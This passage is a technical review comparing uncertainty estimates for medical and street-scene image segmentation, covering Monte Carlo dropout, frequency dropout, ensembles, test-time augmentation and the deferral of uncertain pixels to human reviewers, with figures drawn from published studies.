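| Prostate, peripheral zone | 4.60 | 4.40 | 4.58 | 7.85 |
| Prostate, transitional zone | 3.97 | 4.25 | 4.86 | 10.73 |
| Liver | 6.73 | 6.90 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Liver tumour | 1.78 | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.90 |

On the prostate, Rate-In helped mainly by avoiding dropout rates that were too high. If each method uses its best setting out of 1%, 5% and 10%, the ECE is only 1% to 7% lower with Rate-In, so trying a few low fixed rates would give most of the benefit. The ECE also doesn't test the variance, and in the prostate comparison described earlier, Rate-In detected errors only slightly better than a high fixed rate. Rate-In takes between a few seconds and 90 seconds per three-dimensional scan to choose the rates, in addition to the time for the passes.

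Rate-In may also weaken the signal that separates familiar from unfamiliar images, because it targets the same information loss in every image. The segmentation tests did not measure this effect.

### Dropping frequencies instead of units

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout*, Zeevi, Staib and Onofrey (2025) propose dropping frequencies from a feature map instead of single positions. They argue that switching off single positions leaves holes in the map, which break up real edges and create false ones. They use the Fourier transform to rewrite the map as a sum of waves of different frequencies, remove some of the waves at random, and transform the rest back. This changes the texture of the whole map but leaves its structures in place.

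The study added both kinds of dropout to networks that others had trained, and tested them on 36 prostate MRI scans, 37 liver CT scans and 40 chest X-rays. It tried six dropout rates from 0.01 to 0.32 and three placements (first half, second half or both), with 30 passes each. It measured uncertainty as the standard deviation across passes and compared it with the errors of the network without dropout.

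At its best setting, frequency dropout was better calibrated than ordinary dropout on all three tasks. The best settings differed between tasks, with high rates working better for the liver and low rates for the lungs. For the liver and most prostate tests, ordinary dropout did better when applied to the first half of the network or all of it, and frequency dropout did better when applied to the second half.

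The numerical difference was clearest for liver tumours, where ordinary dropout reduced the Dice score by 11.7% relative to the network without dropout and frequency dropout raised it by 3.5%. For the other structures, neither changed the score by much more than 1%.

Zeevi and colleagues compared the best of 18 settings for each method and don't describe using separate scans to choose them, so both results are probably too optimistic. Their ordinary dropout also removes single positions, while many segmentation networks drop whole channels. Channel dropout doesn't leave gaps at single positions, so the main argument for frequency dropout doesn't apply to it in the same way.

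### Dropout added after training

Adding dropout to a trained network avoids retraining it, but the network was not trained to work with missing units. When Zeevi and colleagues added a constant 5% dropout to a trained classifier of kidney-cell images, its accuracy fell from 68% to 53%. At 20% dropout it fell to 9%, worse than guessing among the eight classes. A blood-cell classifier lost less accuracy, falling from 97% to 95% at 5% dropout and to 58% at 20%.

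Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, analysed this case for regression. As the rate rises, the prediction error grows quickly, so only small rates are acceptable. Small rates, however, produce a variance far below the squared error. They therefore multiply the variance by a constant C, which they fit on validation data by minimising the average of

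e² / (C s²) + log(C s²),

where e is the error of a prediction and s² its variance over passes. This is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, apart from constants. Setting its derivative with respect to C to zero gives

C = average of e² / s².

Suppose three validation points have squared errors of 4, 1 and 9 and variances of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20. The ratios of squared error to variance are 40, 20 and 45. Their mean, C, is 35, and multiplying each variance by C gives 3.5, 1.75 and 7. Ledda and colleagues compute C for each candidate dropout rate and keep the rate with the lowest total. After rescaling, they found dropout added after training competitive with dropout used in training on eight standard datasets and five crowd-counting datasets.

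A few confident errors can inflate C for all the other points. For example, a point with a squared error of 1 and a variance of 0.001 contributes a ratio of 1,000 to the formula. Ledda and colleagues also point out that minimising the negative log-likelihood doesn't guarantee good calibration.

Multiplying the variance by a constant doesn't change the order of the pixels, and it converts variance poorly into an error rate. Adding dropout only after training doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse. In the brain tumour study of Wong and colleagues, the network with dropout added this way had nearly the same AUROC as the one trained with dropout.

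### How many passes are enough?

The variance over T passes is an estimate of the value that infinitely many passes would give. If the probabilities at a pixel are roughly normal with true variance s², the sample variance multiplied by (T − 1)/s² follows a chi-squared distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean T − 1 and variance 2(T − 1). Dividing its standard deviation by its mean gives the relative error of the estimate:

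√(2(T − 1)) / (T − 1) = √(2 / (T − 1)).

The table also gives the chance of ranking two pixels in the wrong order when one has 1.5 or 2 times the true variance of the other, if their sampling errors are independent.

| Passes | Relative error of the variance | Wrong order, ratio 1.5 | Wrong order, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 28% | 16% |
| 20 | 32% | 19% | 7% |
| 50 | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | 14% | 2% | less than 0.1% |

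Halving the error in the variance estimate takes about four times as many passes, and an error of 10% takes about 200 passes. This error hardly matters when comparing pixels across a whole scan, because the variance at an object's edge can be many times that of the background. It matters within the uncertain regions, where the variances are similar. Comparisons between neighbouring pixels are less affected than you would expect from the table, because each pass drops the same channels for both pixels and their estimates tend to rise and fall together.

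Saumya B's study used 50 passes, and its failure at the tumour edge was not caused by using too few. Along the edge, the standard deviation of the variance was a quarter to a third of its mean, and sampling error alone would produce about 20% of the mean. Sampling error could therefore account for up to roughly two thirds of the variance in these values, and at that upper limit it would shrink a correlation to about 0.6 of its true value. The best edge correlation was 0.045, so even an unlimited number of passes would probably have given less than 0.08.

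The normal approximation fails for rare events. Suppose each pass has a 5% chance of giving a small lesion a probability of 1, and otherwise gives it a probability of 0. The true variance is 0.0475, but there is a 36% chance that none of 20 passes detects the lesion, in which case the estimated variance is exactly zero. With 50 passes, that chance is 8%.

Researchers often choose the number of passes by looking at the segmentation, which settles in far fewer passes than the variance does. *Automatic segmentation with detection of local segmentation failures in cardiac MRI* compared 1 to 60 passes on heart scans. For a U-Net, the average Dice score rose from 0.896 with one pass to 0.902 with ten and then stayed there. The study therefore used ten, which leaves an error of almost half in the estimate of each pixel's variance.

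Everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result on every pass, so the software can compute it once. Placing dropout late in the network therefore reduces the computation each extra pass needs, but it also limits what can vary between passes.

### Variance, entropy or mutual information

Predictive entropy should find more errors than the variance because it is also high at ambiguous pixels on which all passes agree. The largest comparison supports this, with qualifications. Camarasa and colleagues trained 144 networks to outline the wall and inner channel of the carotid artery on MRI. The networks differed in number of training scans (3 to 69), dropout rate (0.1 to 0.9) and kind of noise. Half used ordinary dropout, and the others multiplied each feature map by a random number from a normal distribution. Each network made 50 passes on 52 test patients, and the group ranked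 the uncertainty scores by the area under the precision-recall curve for errors.

Predictive entropy beat the class-averaged variance in an estimated 63% to 78% of networks, and mutual information beat it in 54% to 70%. Entropy and mutual information did not differ clearly. An earlier version of the work, *Quantitative Comparison of Monte-Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Measures for Multi-class Segmentation* (Camarasa, Bos and colleagues, 2020), recommended the averaged variance but tested neither predictive entropy nor mutual information.

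For one class against all the others, entropy had a larger advantage. It beat the variance in 89% to 97% of networks for the vessel wall and 94% to 99% for the inner channel. Mutual information did worse than the variance in nearly all networks. This entropy depends only on the probability averaged across passes, so for a single class the average ranked errors better than the disagreement between passes did.

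The intervals are too narrow because they treat the 144 networks as independent, although the networks shared the same patients. They also reflect only how often one score won, not by how much. Which score won also depended on the test. The BraTS tumour challenge uses a metric that discards voxels at thresholds spread across the uncertainty range and penalises the loss of correct ones. On that metric, the variance beat the same one-class entropy in at least 96% of networks for every class, probably because entropy gives high values to many correct voxels near edges.

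Later results are mixed. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, entropy had a slightly lower AUROC than mutual information in one network and a slightly higher one in the other. The cardiac study found an advantage for variation between passes, but it computed entropy from a single pass. The standard deviation over ten passes generally left fewer errors among the voxels the network kept, and it detected local failures at a higher rate. Single-pass entropy was slightly better at identifying slices that contained a failure. Predictive entropy over all passes has the most support as a default for finding errors, but its advantage may be small.

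### Why a Dice loss makes networks overconfident

Cross-entropy rewards honest probabilities. If a share q of similar-looking pixels is foreground, the average loss −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) is lowest at p = q. The soft Dice loss is 1 − D, where

D = 2 × sum of (p × y) / (sum of p + sum of y).

Raising the probability at one pixel changes D in proportion to 2y − D. Averaged over the similar pixels, this is 2q − D, which is positive when q is above D/2 and negative when it is below. If D is 0.9, the loss pushes pixels with q above 0.45 towards a probability of 1 and those with q below 0.45 towards 0, so a boundary pixel that is foreground half the time gets a probability near 1.

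The effect on the entropy of a single pass is severe, because entropy is low wherever the probability is near 0 or 1. The variance across passes can be less affected, because dropout can move an ambiguous pixel from one extreme to the other on some passes. The variance is then high even though every single pass looks certain.

The cardiac study fits this account. Its researchers trained three networks on heart scans of 100 patients, each with soft Dice loss and, separately, with cross-entropy or, for one network, the Brier loss, a squared error that also rewards well-calibrated probabilities. Many correct voxels near edges were uncertain, so instead of applying a threshold to the uncertainty map, they trained a second network to predict from the scan and the map which patches of 8 × 8 voxels contained a serious error.

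Besides the lower detection rates mentioned earlier, errors had high uncertainty less often in networks trained with soft Dice than in those trained with cross-entropy. The difference was larger for single-pass entropy than for the standard deviation over passes. Soft Dice improved the Dice scores of the two networks by only 0.003 to 0.011.

### Training a network to be uncertain where it is wrong

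A loss can also target the uncertainty directly. Mody, Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty-Error Correspondence in Deep Bayesian Medical Image Segmentation*, added a term to cross-entropy based on the voxel version of PAvPU. During training, each voxel is accurate or inaccurate, and certain or uncertain. The term is

ln(1 + (AU + IC) / (AC + IU)),

with the letters used earlier, so it is smallest when no voxel is accurate and uncertain or inaccurate and certain. Hard counts have no slope, so they replace them with smooth versions weighted by each voxel's entropy and probability, and average the term over many thresholds. The formula in the paper has a minus sign in front of the logarithm, which would reward the wrong combinations.

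The networks draw some of their weights from normal distributions instead of using dropout, and the uncertainty score is the predictive entropy. They were trained on 33 head-and-neck CT scans or 66 prostate MRI scans and, for each organ, tested on scans from the same source and from elsewhere.

| Test scans | AUROC, ordinary loss | AUROC, added term | Precision-recall area, ordinary loss | Precision-recall area, added term |
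|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck, same source | 0.741 | 0.761 | 0.221 | 0.251 |
| Head and neck, elsewhere | 0.648 | 0.658 | 0.277 | 0.301 |
| Prostate, same source | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.291 | 0.305 |
| Prostate, elsewhere | 0.891 | 0.906 | 0.257 | 0.262 |

All the gains were statistically significant but small. The same term did not help a network without random weights, whose AUROC changed by between −0.014 and +0.003. On the prostate scans from elsewhere, the term also raised the Dice score from 0.706 to 0.763, so the networks trained with and without it made different errors, and the comparison there reflects more than a difference in uncertainty.

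Losses that aim at calibration did not have the same effect. Label smoothing trains a network on softened labels, such as 0.95 instead of 1. On the head-and-neck scans from the same source, it improved an ordinary network's ECE from 9.0% to 7.5% but worsened its AUROC from 0.730 to 0.626. Both final values were the lowest of the 11 methods.

Mody and colleagues removed thin errors from the error map before scoring, reasoning that they resemble normal differences between observers and need no correction. Their results therefore leave out most of the narrow boundary errors, which dropout variance detected least reliably in the earlier tests.

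## Do stochastic passes do better than one pass, an ensemble or test-time augmentation?

Running a network 50 times with dropout can take 50 times as much computing as running it once. A single run already gives a probability at every pixel, and the entropy of those probabilities gives an uncertainty map without further runs. Deep ensembles and test-time augmentation also compare several predictions, so dropout should be compared with them as well.

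### What each method varies

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights and train separately. Test-time augmentation runs one network on flipped, rescaled or noisy copies of the image and reverses each flip or rescaling before comparing the outputs. The formulas for variance, entropy and mutual information are the same as for dropout, but use one prediction per network or per copy instead of one per dropout pass.

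| Method | What differs between predictions | Extra training | Computing per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | Nothing | None | One pass |
| MC dropout | Which units are off | None for a network that already has dropout | One pass per sample, less if the software reuses the early layers |
| Deep ensemble | All the trained weights | One full training per network | One pass per network |
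| Deep sub-ensemble | The weights of the last part only | Several copies of the last part | One run of the shared part, then one per copy |
| Test-time augmentation | The input image | None | One pass per copy |
| Stochastic segmentation network | Samples from a learned distribution of masks | A different loss | One pass, then cheap sampling |

Dropout can be much faster than you would expect from the number of passes. In Maganti's retinal tests, where dropout came just before the output layer, an ensemble of five networks took about four times as long as the dropout model.

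The meaning of disagreement between predictions also depends on what the method varies. Monteiro and colleagues' stochastic segmentation network learns a normal distribution over the raw scores of the whole image and draws complete masks from it. If it has learned how annotators differ, its samples differ in the same places, so their disagreement points to ambiguous data and the remaining expected entropy points to missing knowledge. Dropout is usually interpreted the other way round, with disagreement pointing to missing knowledge and expected entropy to ambiguous data.

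Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty test-time augmentation measures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes it as a way to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, as did the researchers who developed it for medical images. In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) argue that it measures epistemic uncertainty. They reason that networks usually train on flipped and noisy copies of the training images, so training pushes them to give every copy the same answer. If the answers differ across copies of a new image, that image is probably unlike the training data, and adding it to the training set would remove the difference.

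This argument holds only for alterations that were used in training. *U-SEG*, for example, leaves out noisy copies because they made the results much worse. This probably happened because the training images had no added noise.

### Why one pass is the baseline

The idea of using a single pass to find errors comes from Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, they found that correctly classified examples tend to have a higher maximum softmax probability than errors or unfamiliar inputs. The uncertainty score can be either 1 minus that probability or the softmax entropy, and with two classes both rank the pixels in the same order.

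Sampling can improve on this baseline by giving better probabilities or by showing how much the passes disagree. This disagreement may add little information, because the softmax effect described earlier can make the variance highest near a probability of 0.5, where the entropy of one pass is also highest.

The first benefit arises because averaging lowers confidence. Suppose three networks each label a pixel with 95% confidence, two of them as a car and one as a truck. The average probability of "car" is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05)/3 = 0.65. Each prediction gives the winning class at most its own highest probability, so the confidence of the average can't exceed the average confidence of the separate predictions. This improves calibration if the separate predictions are overconfident, and worsens it if they are calibrated or underconfident. For dropout, the limit is set by the stochastic passes,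 so the average can still be more confident than the ordinary pass, which isn't part of it.

Averaging lowers confidence more when the predictions disagree more, which may be why it hardly changed the calibration of Jungo and colleagues' network with moderate dropout.

### Ensembles against dropout

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, compared the two methods at equal numbers of samples, from 1 to 16. Earlier comparisons had used a fixed number of samples, so it was hard to tell whether one method needed more than the other.

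For segmentation, they trained networks on 2,975 synthetic street scenes and tested them on 500 real photographs from Cityscapes. They wanted a difficult test because a self-driving car will meet weather and streets that its training data did not cover. They trained 26 ordinary networks and drew ensembles from them at random. For dropout, they trained eight networks, with a dropout rate of 0.5 after each of the last four blocks of the feature extractor. They scored uncertainty by predictive entropy for both methods.

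AUSE and ECE both improved with more samples, generally faster for the ensembles than for dropout. The ensembles' ECE fell sharply and then levelled off as their predictions went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Dropout stopped improving while its predictions were still somewhat overconfident. This would be expected if separately trained networks disagree more than thinned versions of one network do.

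In a second task, the networks predicted the distance to every pixel and a noise level, which allowed a more direct test of calibration. Gustafsson and colleagues counted how often the true distance lay inside the predicted interval at each of 100 confidence levels. With more samples, the intervals became better calibrated for the ensembles and worse for dropout. Dropout did rank the errors better with more passes, but the ensembles ranked them better still.

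They attribute the ensemble's advantage to the many different sets of weights that fit the training data well. Training from different starting points tends to reach different ones, so an ensemble of even a few networks includes solutions that dropout, which varies one trained network, does not reach. They add that careful tuning of dropout might close the gap on individual tasks. An ensemble has fewer settings to tune, and its networks can train in parallel.

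Results on medical images, including those of Mehrtash and colleagues, are consistent with this. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) shows how much more an ensemble's predictions can differ.

| | MC dropout, 10 passes | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 95.95% | 96.07% |
| Expected calibration error | 3.67% | 3.00% |
| Mean predictive entropy | 0.009 | 0.021 |
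| Mean mutual information | 0.002 | 0.013 |

Dropout and the ensemble were almost equally accurate, but the ensemble's mutual information was more than six times as high. The published averages show that both were still overconfident. The entropy of a two-class probability, in bits, is at least twice the chance of error, so a calibrated network that mislabels about 4% of pixels must have a mean entropy of at least 0.08 bits, or 0.055 nats, the unit used in the table. Dropout's mean entropy was about a sixth of that minimum, and the ensemble's was about two fifths.

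### Five methods on the same tasks

Kahl and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested a single pass, ten dropout passes, an ensemble of five networks, test-time augmentation and a stochastic segmentation network, and trained each three times.

One set of tests used CT scans of 901 lung nodules that four radiologists had outlined. The researchers held back nodules of a rarer texture as the unfamiliar cases in one test and malignant nodules in another. The other set used street scenes, with images from the video game GTA V for training and real Cityscapes photographs as the unfamiliar data. To create ambiguity in the street scenes, the researchers randomly changed the labels of five classes, such as "car" and "road", with a probability of one third.

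The table gives some of their results. "Failures" is the AURC for picking out whole images with low Dice scores (lower is better). "Unfamiliar" is the AUROC for telling shifted images from ordinary ones (higher is better). "Calibration" is the average calibration error on images like those in training, after Platt scaling (lower is better). The lung columns come from the texture test.

| Method | Failures, lung | Failures, street | Unfamiliar, lung | Unfamiliar, street | Calibration, lung | Calibration, street |
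|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.177 | 0.242 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.299 | 0.131 |
| MC dropout | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.195 | 0.151 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.161 | 0.240 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.200 | 0.156 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.168 | 0.243 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.228 | 0.154 |
| Stochastic segmentation network | 0.185 | 0.301 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.097 | 0.161 |

The columns use different uncertainty scores. For failures and calibration, the four sampling methods use predictive entropy. For unfamiliar images, they use the score that should measure missing knowledge, which is mutual information for the first three and expected entropy for the stochastic segmentation network. The single pass always uses 1 minus the maximum probability, so the choice of score may explain some of the gap between it and the sampling methods.

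Sampling improved failure detection a little on the lung scans and not at all on the street scenes, where the first four methods scored within 0.005 of each other. The stochastic segmentation network did worse there, mainly because its segmentations were less accurate, with a Dice score of 0.65 compared with about 0.72 for the others.

The differences are much larger for unfamiliar images. On street scenes, the ensemble and test-time augmentation separated game images from real photographs with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.94. The mutual information of the dropout passes did no better than chance, and worse than a single pass. The lung figures are less certain because that test had only 62 nodules.

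Dropout did comparatively well on calibration. On the lung scans it roughly matched the ensemble, and both were much better than a single pass. The single pass was best on the game images, but on the real photographs its calibration error rose to 0.172, while dropout's stayed at 0.151.

Across all their tasks, Kahl and colleagues judge ensembles the most robust method and test-time augmentation a good alternative that takes less compute. Dropout's calibration was near or above average. When they used uncertainty to choose which images to label next, dropout did well on the lung scans, but no method beat the average on every dataset, and the gains over choosing images at random were often marginal.

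### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be told apart?

Kahl and colleagues also tested the claim that expected entropy measures ambiguity in the data and mutual information measures missing knowledge. To test the part about ambiguity, they correlated each uncertainty map with a map of how much the annotators disagreed. The claim held on simulated data, where three simulated annotators outlined blurred-edged spheres differently, but it mostly did not hold on real images.

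| Dropout score | Simulated shapes | Lung nodules | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected entropy | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Mutual information | 0.47 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

Radiologists disagree mostly about the edges of nodules, and both scores are high there, so they correlate with the disagreement about equally well. In the street scenes, the random label changes affected entire objects, but dropout, the ensemble and test-time augmentation marked the edges of the objects, which explains their low correlations. Only the stochastic segmentation network marked the whole ambiguous areas, and its own measure of ambiguity had a correlation of 0.70.

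Mutual information was more successful in its other use, detecting unfamiliar images, where it generally outperformed expected entropy. Its advantage grew when the training data contained more ambiguity. Dropout on the street scenes was an exception, with an AUROC of 0.68 for expected entropy and 0.51 for mutual information.

The dropout settings may partly explain this. Kahl and colleagues used a rate of 0.5, and in the street-scene network they placed dropout only at the end of each branch. They didn't search widely for better settings. A different placement might have produced more disagreement on the real photographs, but a method that works only after a careful search is at a disadvantage against test-time augmentation that flips the image.

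### Thirty-nine ways to sample, against one pass

*U-SEG* (Michael Smith and Frank Ferrie, May 2026) is the newest large comparison. It covers 39 configurations of one kind of network, Mask2Former, which proposes a fixed number of objects, each with a mask and a set of class probabilities. The comparison includes both semantic segmentation and panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects, such as two cars side by side.

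The proposals can come in a different order on each run, so the proposals have to be matched before the runs are averaged. The researchers paired each mask with the nearest one, by Euclidean distance, from the earlier runs. This worked better than the two alternatives they tried.

They combined the following ingredients.

- Three backbones, the part of the network that extracts features: ResNet50, Swin-B and DINOv2. The last is a foundation model, which has already learned general visual features from a very large collection of images.
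- Two datasets, Cityscapes and VIPER, which contains simulated driving scenes. They also tested networks from each dataset on the other.
- Dropout with 3, 5 or 10 passes, at a rate of 0.1 and only in the pixel decoder, the part that restores the resolution.
- Test-time augmentation with a horizontal flip, two rescaled copies, or both.
- Up to five earlier frames of the same video, shifted to line up with the current one.
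- Combinations of these, with up to 20 samples.

The configurations did not include deep ensembles. Most results are percentage improvements over the same network's best single-pass result.

Failure detection improved least. In the plotted results, individual configurations ranged from roughly 15% worse than one pass to 5% better. For panoptic segmentation, the single pass was usually hard to beat. Where sampling helped, test-time augmentation did at least as well as the more complicated combinations. The ranking of the methods largely followed how well they segmented, as expected with AURC.

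Calibration of semantic segmentation improved much more, by roughly 10% to 50% in the plots, and combining dropout with test-time augmentation sometimes helped further. For panoptic segmentation, some configurations improved calibration by tens of per cent, but in the worst cases the error doubled.

The third task was to recognise street images to which someone had added an object of an unknown class. Sampling often improved results by more than 10%, and mutual information was clearly the best score. Mutual information can't be computed from a single pass, which may explain why the single pass did worse. Using earlier video frames seemed to work especially well, but mostly because the added object was missing from those frames, so comparing frames revealed it.

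Smith and Ferrie found no combination of backbone and dataset for which sampling reliably improved on a single pass. For non-critical applications, they suggest starting with a single pass and adding sampling only after tests under realistic conditions. One reason is that the time per image grew roughly in proportion to the number of samples.

This was not a strong test of dropout, however. With 3 passes, the relative error of a pixel's variance is about 100% by the formula in the previous section, and dropout in the pixel decoder alone cannot show whether the backbone has missed something. On the other hand, the choice of scores favoured sampling. According to the *U-SEG* appendix, sampling methods could use the best of 11 uncertainty scores, while only 6 were available for a single pass. The researchers had no separate images for choosing the score, so the sampling results are probably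 somewhat too good.

### Do foundation models change the result?

DINOv2 did not give better uncertainty than the older backbones in *U-SEG*, but the researchers had trouble training it. Its mean IoU on Cityscapes was 75.2%, compared with 77.4% for the much older ResNet50, so the result is weak evidence about foundation models in general.

A smaller study from August 2026 got better segmentation results. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, added a simple decoder to the encoder of SAM 2, a foundation model for segmentation. They compared a single pass with ten dropout passes, test-time augmentation, a sub-ensemble of ten decoders and evidential deep learning. In evidential deep learning, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class in one pass, and a small total means high uncertainty.

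They used the two conditional probabilities of Mukhoti and Gal, with each image's median uncertainty as the threshold. On Cityscapes, the single pass segmented well, was well calibrated and ran fastest, but its uncertainty estimates were better only than those of evidential learning. Dropout and test-time augmentation therefore separated right pixels from wrong ones better than the single pass did. The sub-ensemble had the best calibration and the best uncertainty estimates, but it segmented slightly worse and took much longer to run.

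Dropout helped even though the only dropout layer came just before the final linear layer. Landgraf and colleagues used predictive entropy as the uncertainty measure for all the methods, and it did slightly better than variance in their tests, so at least part of the gain may come from averaging the passes rather than from disagreement between them.

### Method, score or dataset?

Some of the conflicts between these studies come from how researchers reduce an uncertainty map to one number per image. In Kahl and colleagues' tests on street scenes, the single pass detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.70 when they summed the uncertainty over the image, but 0.33 when they used the most uncertain patch. Switching from the sum to the patch also raised the single pass's AURC for failure detection from 0.242 to 0.265. That difference is almost five times the full range across one pass, dropout,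 the ensemble and test-time augmentation.

*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) studied how to combine pixel uncertainties into one score per image, using ten datasets. The usual method, averaging over all pixels, can give the same score to an image with slight uncertainty everywhere and one with high uncertainty in a small area, although the small area is more likely to be a missed object. If only the most uncertain pixels are averaged, say the top 5%, cropping out the background raises the score.

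Averaging uncertainty over only the pixels above a fixed threshold can make an image look more certain when every pixel has become less certain. Suppose two pixels have uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. Only the first counts, so the average is 0.8. If both rise by 0.15, to 0.95 and 0.55, both count and the average falls to 0.75.

Scores that account for the position of the uncertainty did better in their tests, but none was best on every dataset. Most of their experiments used dropout, but they saw consistent trends when they repeated them with a single pass, an ensemble and test-time augmentation, so this problem affects all the methods.

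The studies probably disagree about calibration because their protocols differed. Gustafsson and colleagues found ensembles better calibrated than dropout on real street photographs, while Kahl and colleagues found dropout slightly better, at 0.151 against 0.156. But Kahl and colleagues first applied Platt scaling to every score, which can correct most of a general tendency toward overconfidence, the main fault Gustafsson and colleagues had seen in dropout. The two studies also weighted the confidence bins differently and used ensembles of different sizes.

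The dataset matters too. In one study, using the same code, sampling improved failure detection on lung nodules but not on street scenes. The kind of unfamiliar input also matters. Mutual information from dropout did not separate video game scenes from real streets, but in *U-SEG* mutual information was the best score for finding one strange object in an otherwise ordinary scene.

The advantage of ensembles over dropout is harder to dismiss, because it appears across different networks, images and scores. It is largest when the test images differ from the training images. Evidence for test-time augmentation is also fairly broad. In Maganti's tests on retinal vessels, it identified wrong pixels much better than dropout did. But it can make the segmentation worse, as it did on the heart scans in *SegWithU*, and its uncertainty estimates are of little use if the averaged masks are poor.

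Most of this evidence concerns whole images. *U-SEG* and *ValUES* both score failure detection by image, which Kahl et al. chose deliberately because a person who has to check a scan will look at all of it. Their calibration tests do use pixels, but don't check whether the uncertain pixels are the misclassified ones. Gustafsson et al. and Landgraf et al. did test that, but with predictive entropy. None of these four studies compares the variance over dropout passes, pixel by pixel, with the entropy of a single pass.

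## How well does the variance work for masking, review and correction?

Users can mask the uncertain pixels in a variance map and leave them out of later measurements, send them to a person for review, or let software change their labels. A threshold decides which pixels count as uncertain, and lowering it removes more errors but sets aside more pixels. To decide about a whole organ or scan, software first has to combine many pixel values into one score.

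### Deferring retinal pixels to a person

Maganti tested pixel-level review on photographs of the retina, in which a U-Net marked the blood vessels. The network trained on 16 images from DRIVE, a public collection, with 4 more for choosing thresholds and 20 for testing. The uncertainty maps came from the same two methods as in the calibration test described earlier, 30 dropout passes (AUROC for errors 0.722) and six flipped and rotated copies of each image (0.881). Maganti then compared three rules for choosing which pixels to defer, that is, hand over to a person:

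- One threshold for all images, chosen on the validation images.
- A fixed share of each image, always its most uncertain pixels.
- A confidence-weighted score, u × (1 − c), with one threshold for all images. Here u is the uncertainty and c = 2|m − 0.5|, which is 0 when the averaged probability m is 0.5 and 1 when it is 0 or 1.

The confidence-weighted rule gives higher scores to pixels whose averaged probability is near 50%. If two pixels both have an uncertainty of 0.05, one with an averaged probability of 0.52 scores 0.048, while one with 0.92 scores 0.008.

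In the table, the last two columns follow from the published error rates.

| Uncertainty and rule | Pixels deferred | Error rate of the rest | Share of all errors deferred | Deferred pixels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, one threshold | 33.4% | 4.8% | 51% | 10% |
| Dropout, fixed share per image | 25.0% | 3.8% | 57% | 15% |
| Dropout, confidence-weighted | 10.9% | 3.4% | 54% | 33% |
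| Copies, one threshold | 13.2% | 2.9% | 61% | 30% |
| Copies, fixed share per image | 25.0% | 1.3% | 85% | 22% |
| Copies, confidence-weighted | 12.1% | 2.9% | 60% | 32% |

The best pairing, the copies with a fixed share per image, deferred 25% of the pixels and lowered the error rate from 6.4% over all pixels to 1.3% over those the network kept. The deferred pixels contained about 85% of the errors. Maganti reports that about 80% of the errors were removed, but that figure is the relative fall in the error rate.

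To find those errors, a reviewer would have to check a quarter of a 512 × 512 image, or about 65,000 pixels, of which some 51,000 were already correct. Vessels cover only 10% to 15% of a retinal image, so the deferred area is about twice that of the vessels. Drawing the vessels by hand might be as quick, though Maganti did not test the method with real reviewers.

The 80% may also be too high. In another of Maganti's tables, the best result with 30% of the pixels deferred is 75.4%. By these figures, the remaining errors cover 0.98% of the image when 25% of the pixels are deferred and 1.10% when 30% are. Deferring more pixels in the same order can't leave more errors, so the tables probably describe different runs.

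Dropout with a single threshold did poorly. It deferred a third of all pixels, and only 10% of those were wrong, compared with 6.6% of pixels overall. Confidence weighting cut the deferred share to 11% and caught slightly more errors. The improvement came from the factor 1 − c, which depends on the averaged probability and not on how much the passes disagree. With this factor, dropout deferred wrong pixels about as efficiently as the copies did.

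Maganti does not report how well the averaged probability alone, or the entropy of one ordinary pass, ranks the pixels, which would be an obvious further test. The paper lists an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for the single pass on the grounds that one pass gives no meaningful uncertainty, but the probabilities from one pass can rank the pixels too.

Temperature scaling did not reduce the errors any further for either method.

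### Does this count against dropout in general?

The comparison is weak evidence about Monte Carlo dropout in general, because it used dropout only just before the final layer. Maganti also tried dropout after every encoder block and after every decoder block, which gave AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.76, against 0.77 for the chosen placement in that test. Maganti did not try dropout in the deepest layers only, which worked well for Jungo and colleagues on whole brain tumours.

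The dropout result also varies within the paper. In a test of different numbers of passes, 30 passes gave an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.722 elsewhere. The network in that test had a Dice score of 0.791 instead of 0.763, so Maganti probably trained it separately. With the higher AUROC, the copies' advantage over dropout shrinks from 0.16 to 0.04.

Deferral remained effective on some new images but not on others. On two other retinal collections, the Dice score fell by about 0.065, but the AUROC stayed at 0.846 and 0.835, close to the 0.850 on DRIVE in the same test. Mild artificial noise and blur lowered the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.517, and deferring a fixed share of each image then reduced the error rate by only 7.9%, compared with 45.6% on clean images. Maganti advises users to check the AUROC on a few labelled images at each new site, and to flag whole images instead of pixels if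 it drops below about 0.70.

### Why automatic correction can do harm

Software could correct the flagged labels without a reviewer. With two classes, the simplest correction is to flip every flagged label. This fixes the flagged pixels that were wrong but makes the rest wrong, so it helps only if more than half of the flagged pixels were wrong. With Maganti's best pairing, flipping would fix errors covering 5.4% of the image and create new ones covering 19.6%, raising the error rate from 6.4% to 20.6%.

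Flipping every label in a group of pixels cannot improve accuracy if a two-class network's probabilities are calibrated for that group. The network chooses the more probable label, so at least half of the labels in the group are right, however uncertain they are.

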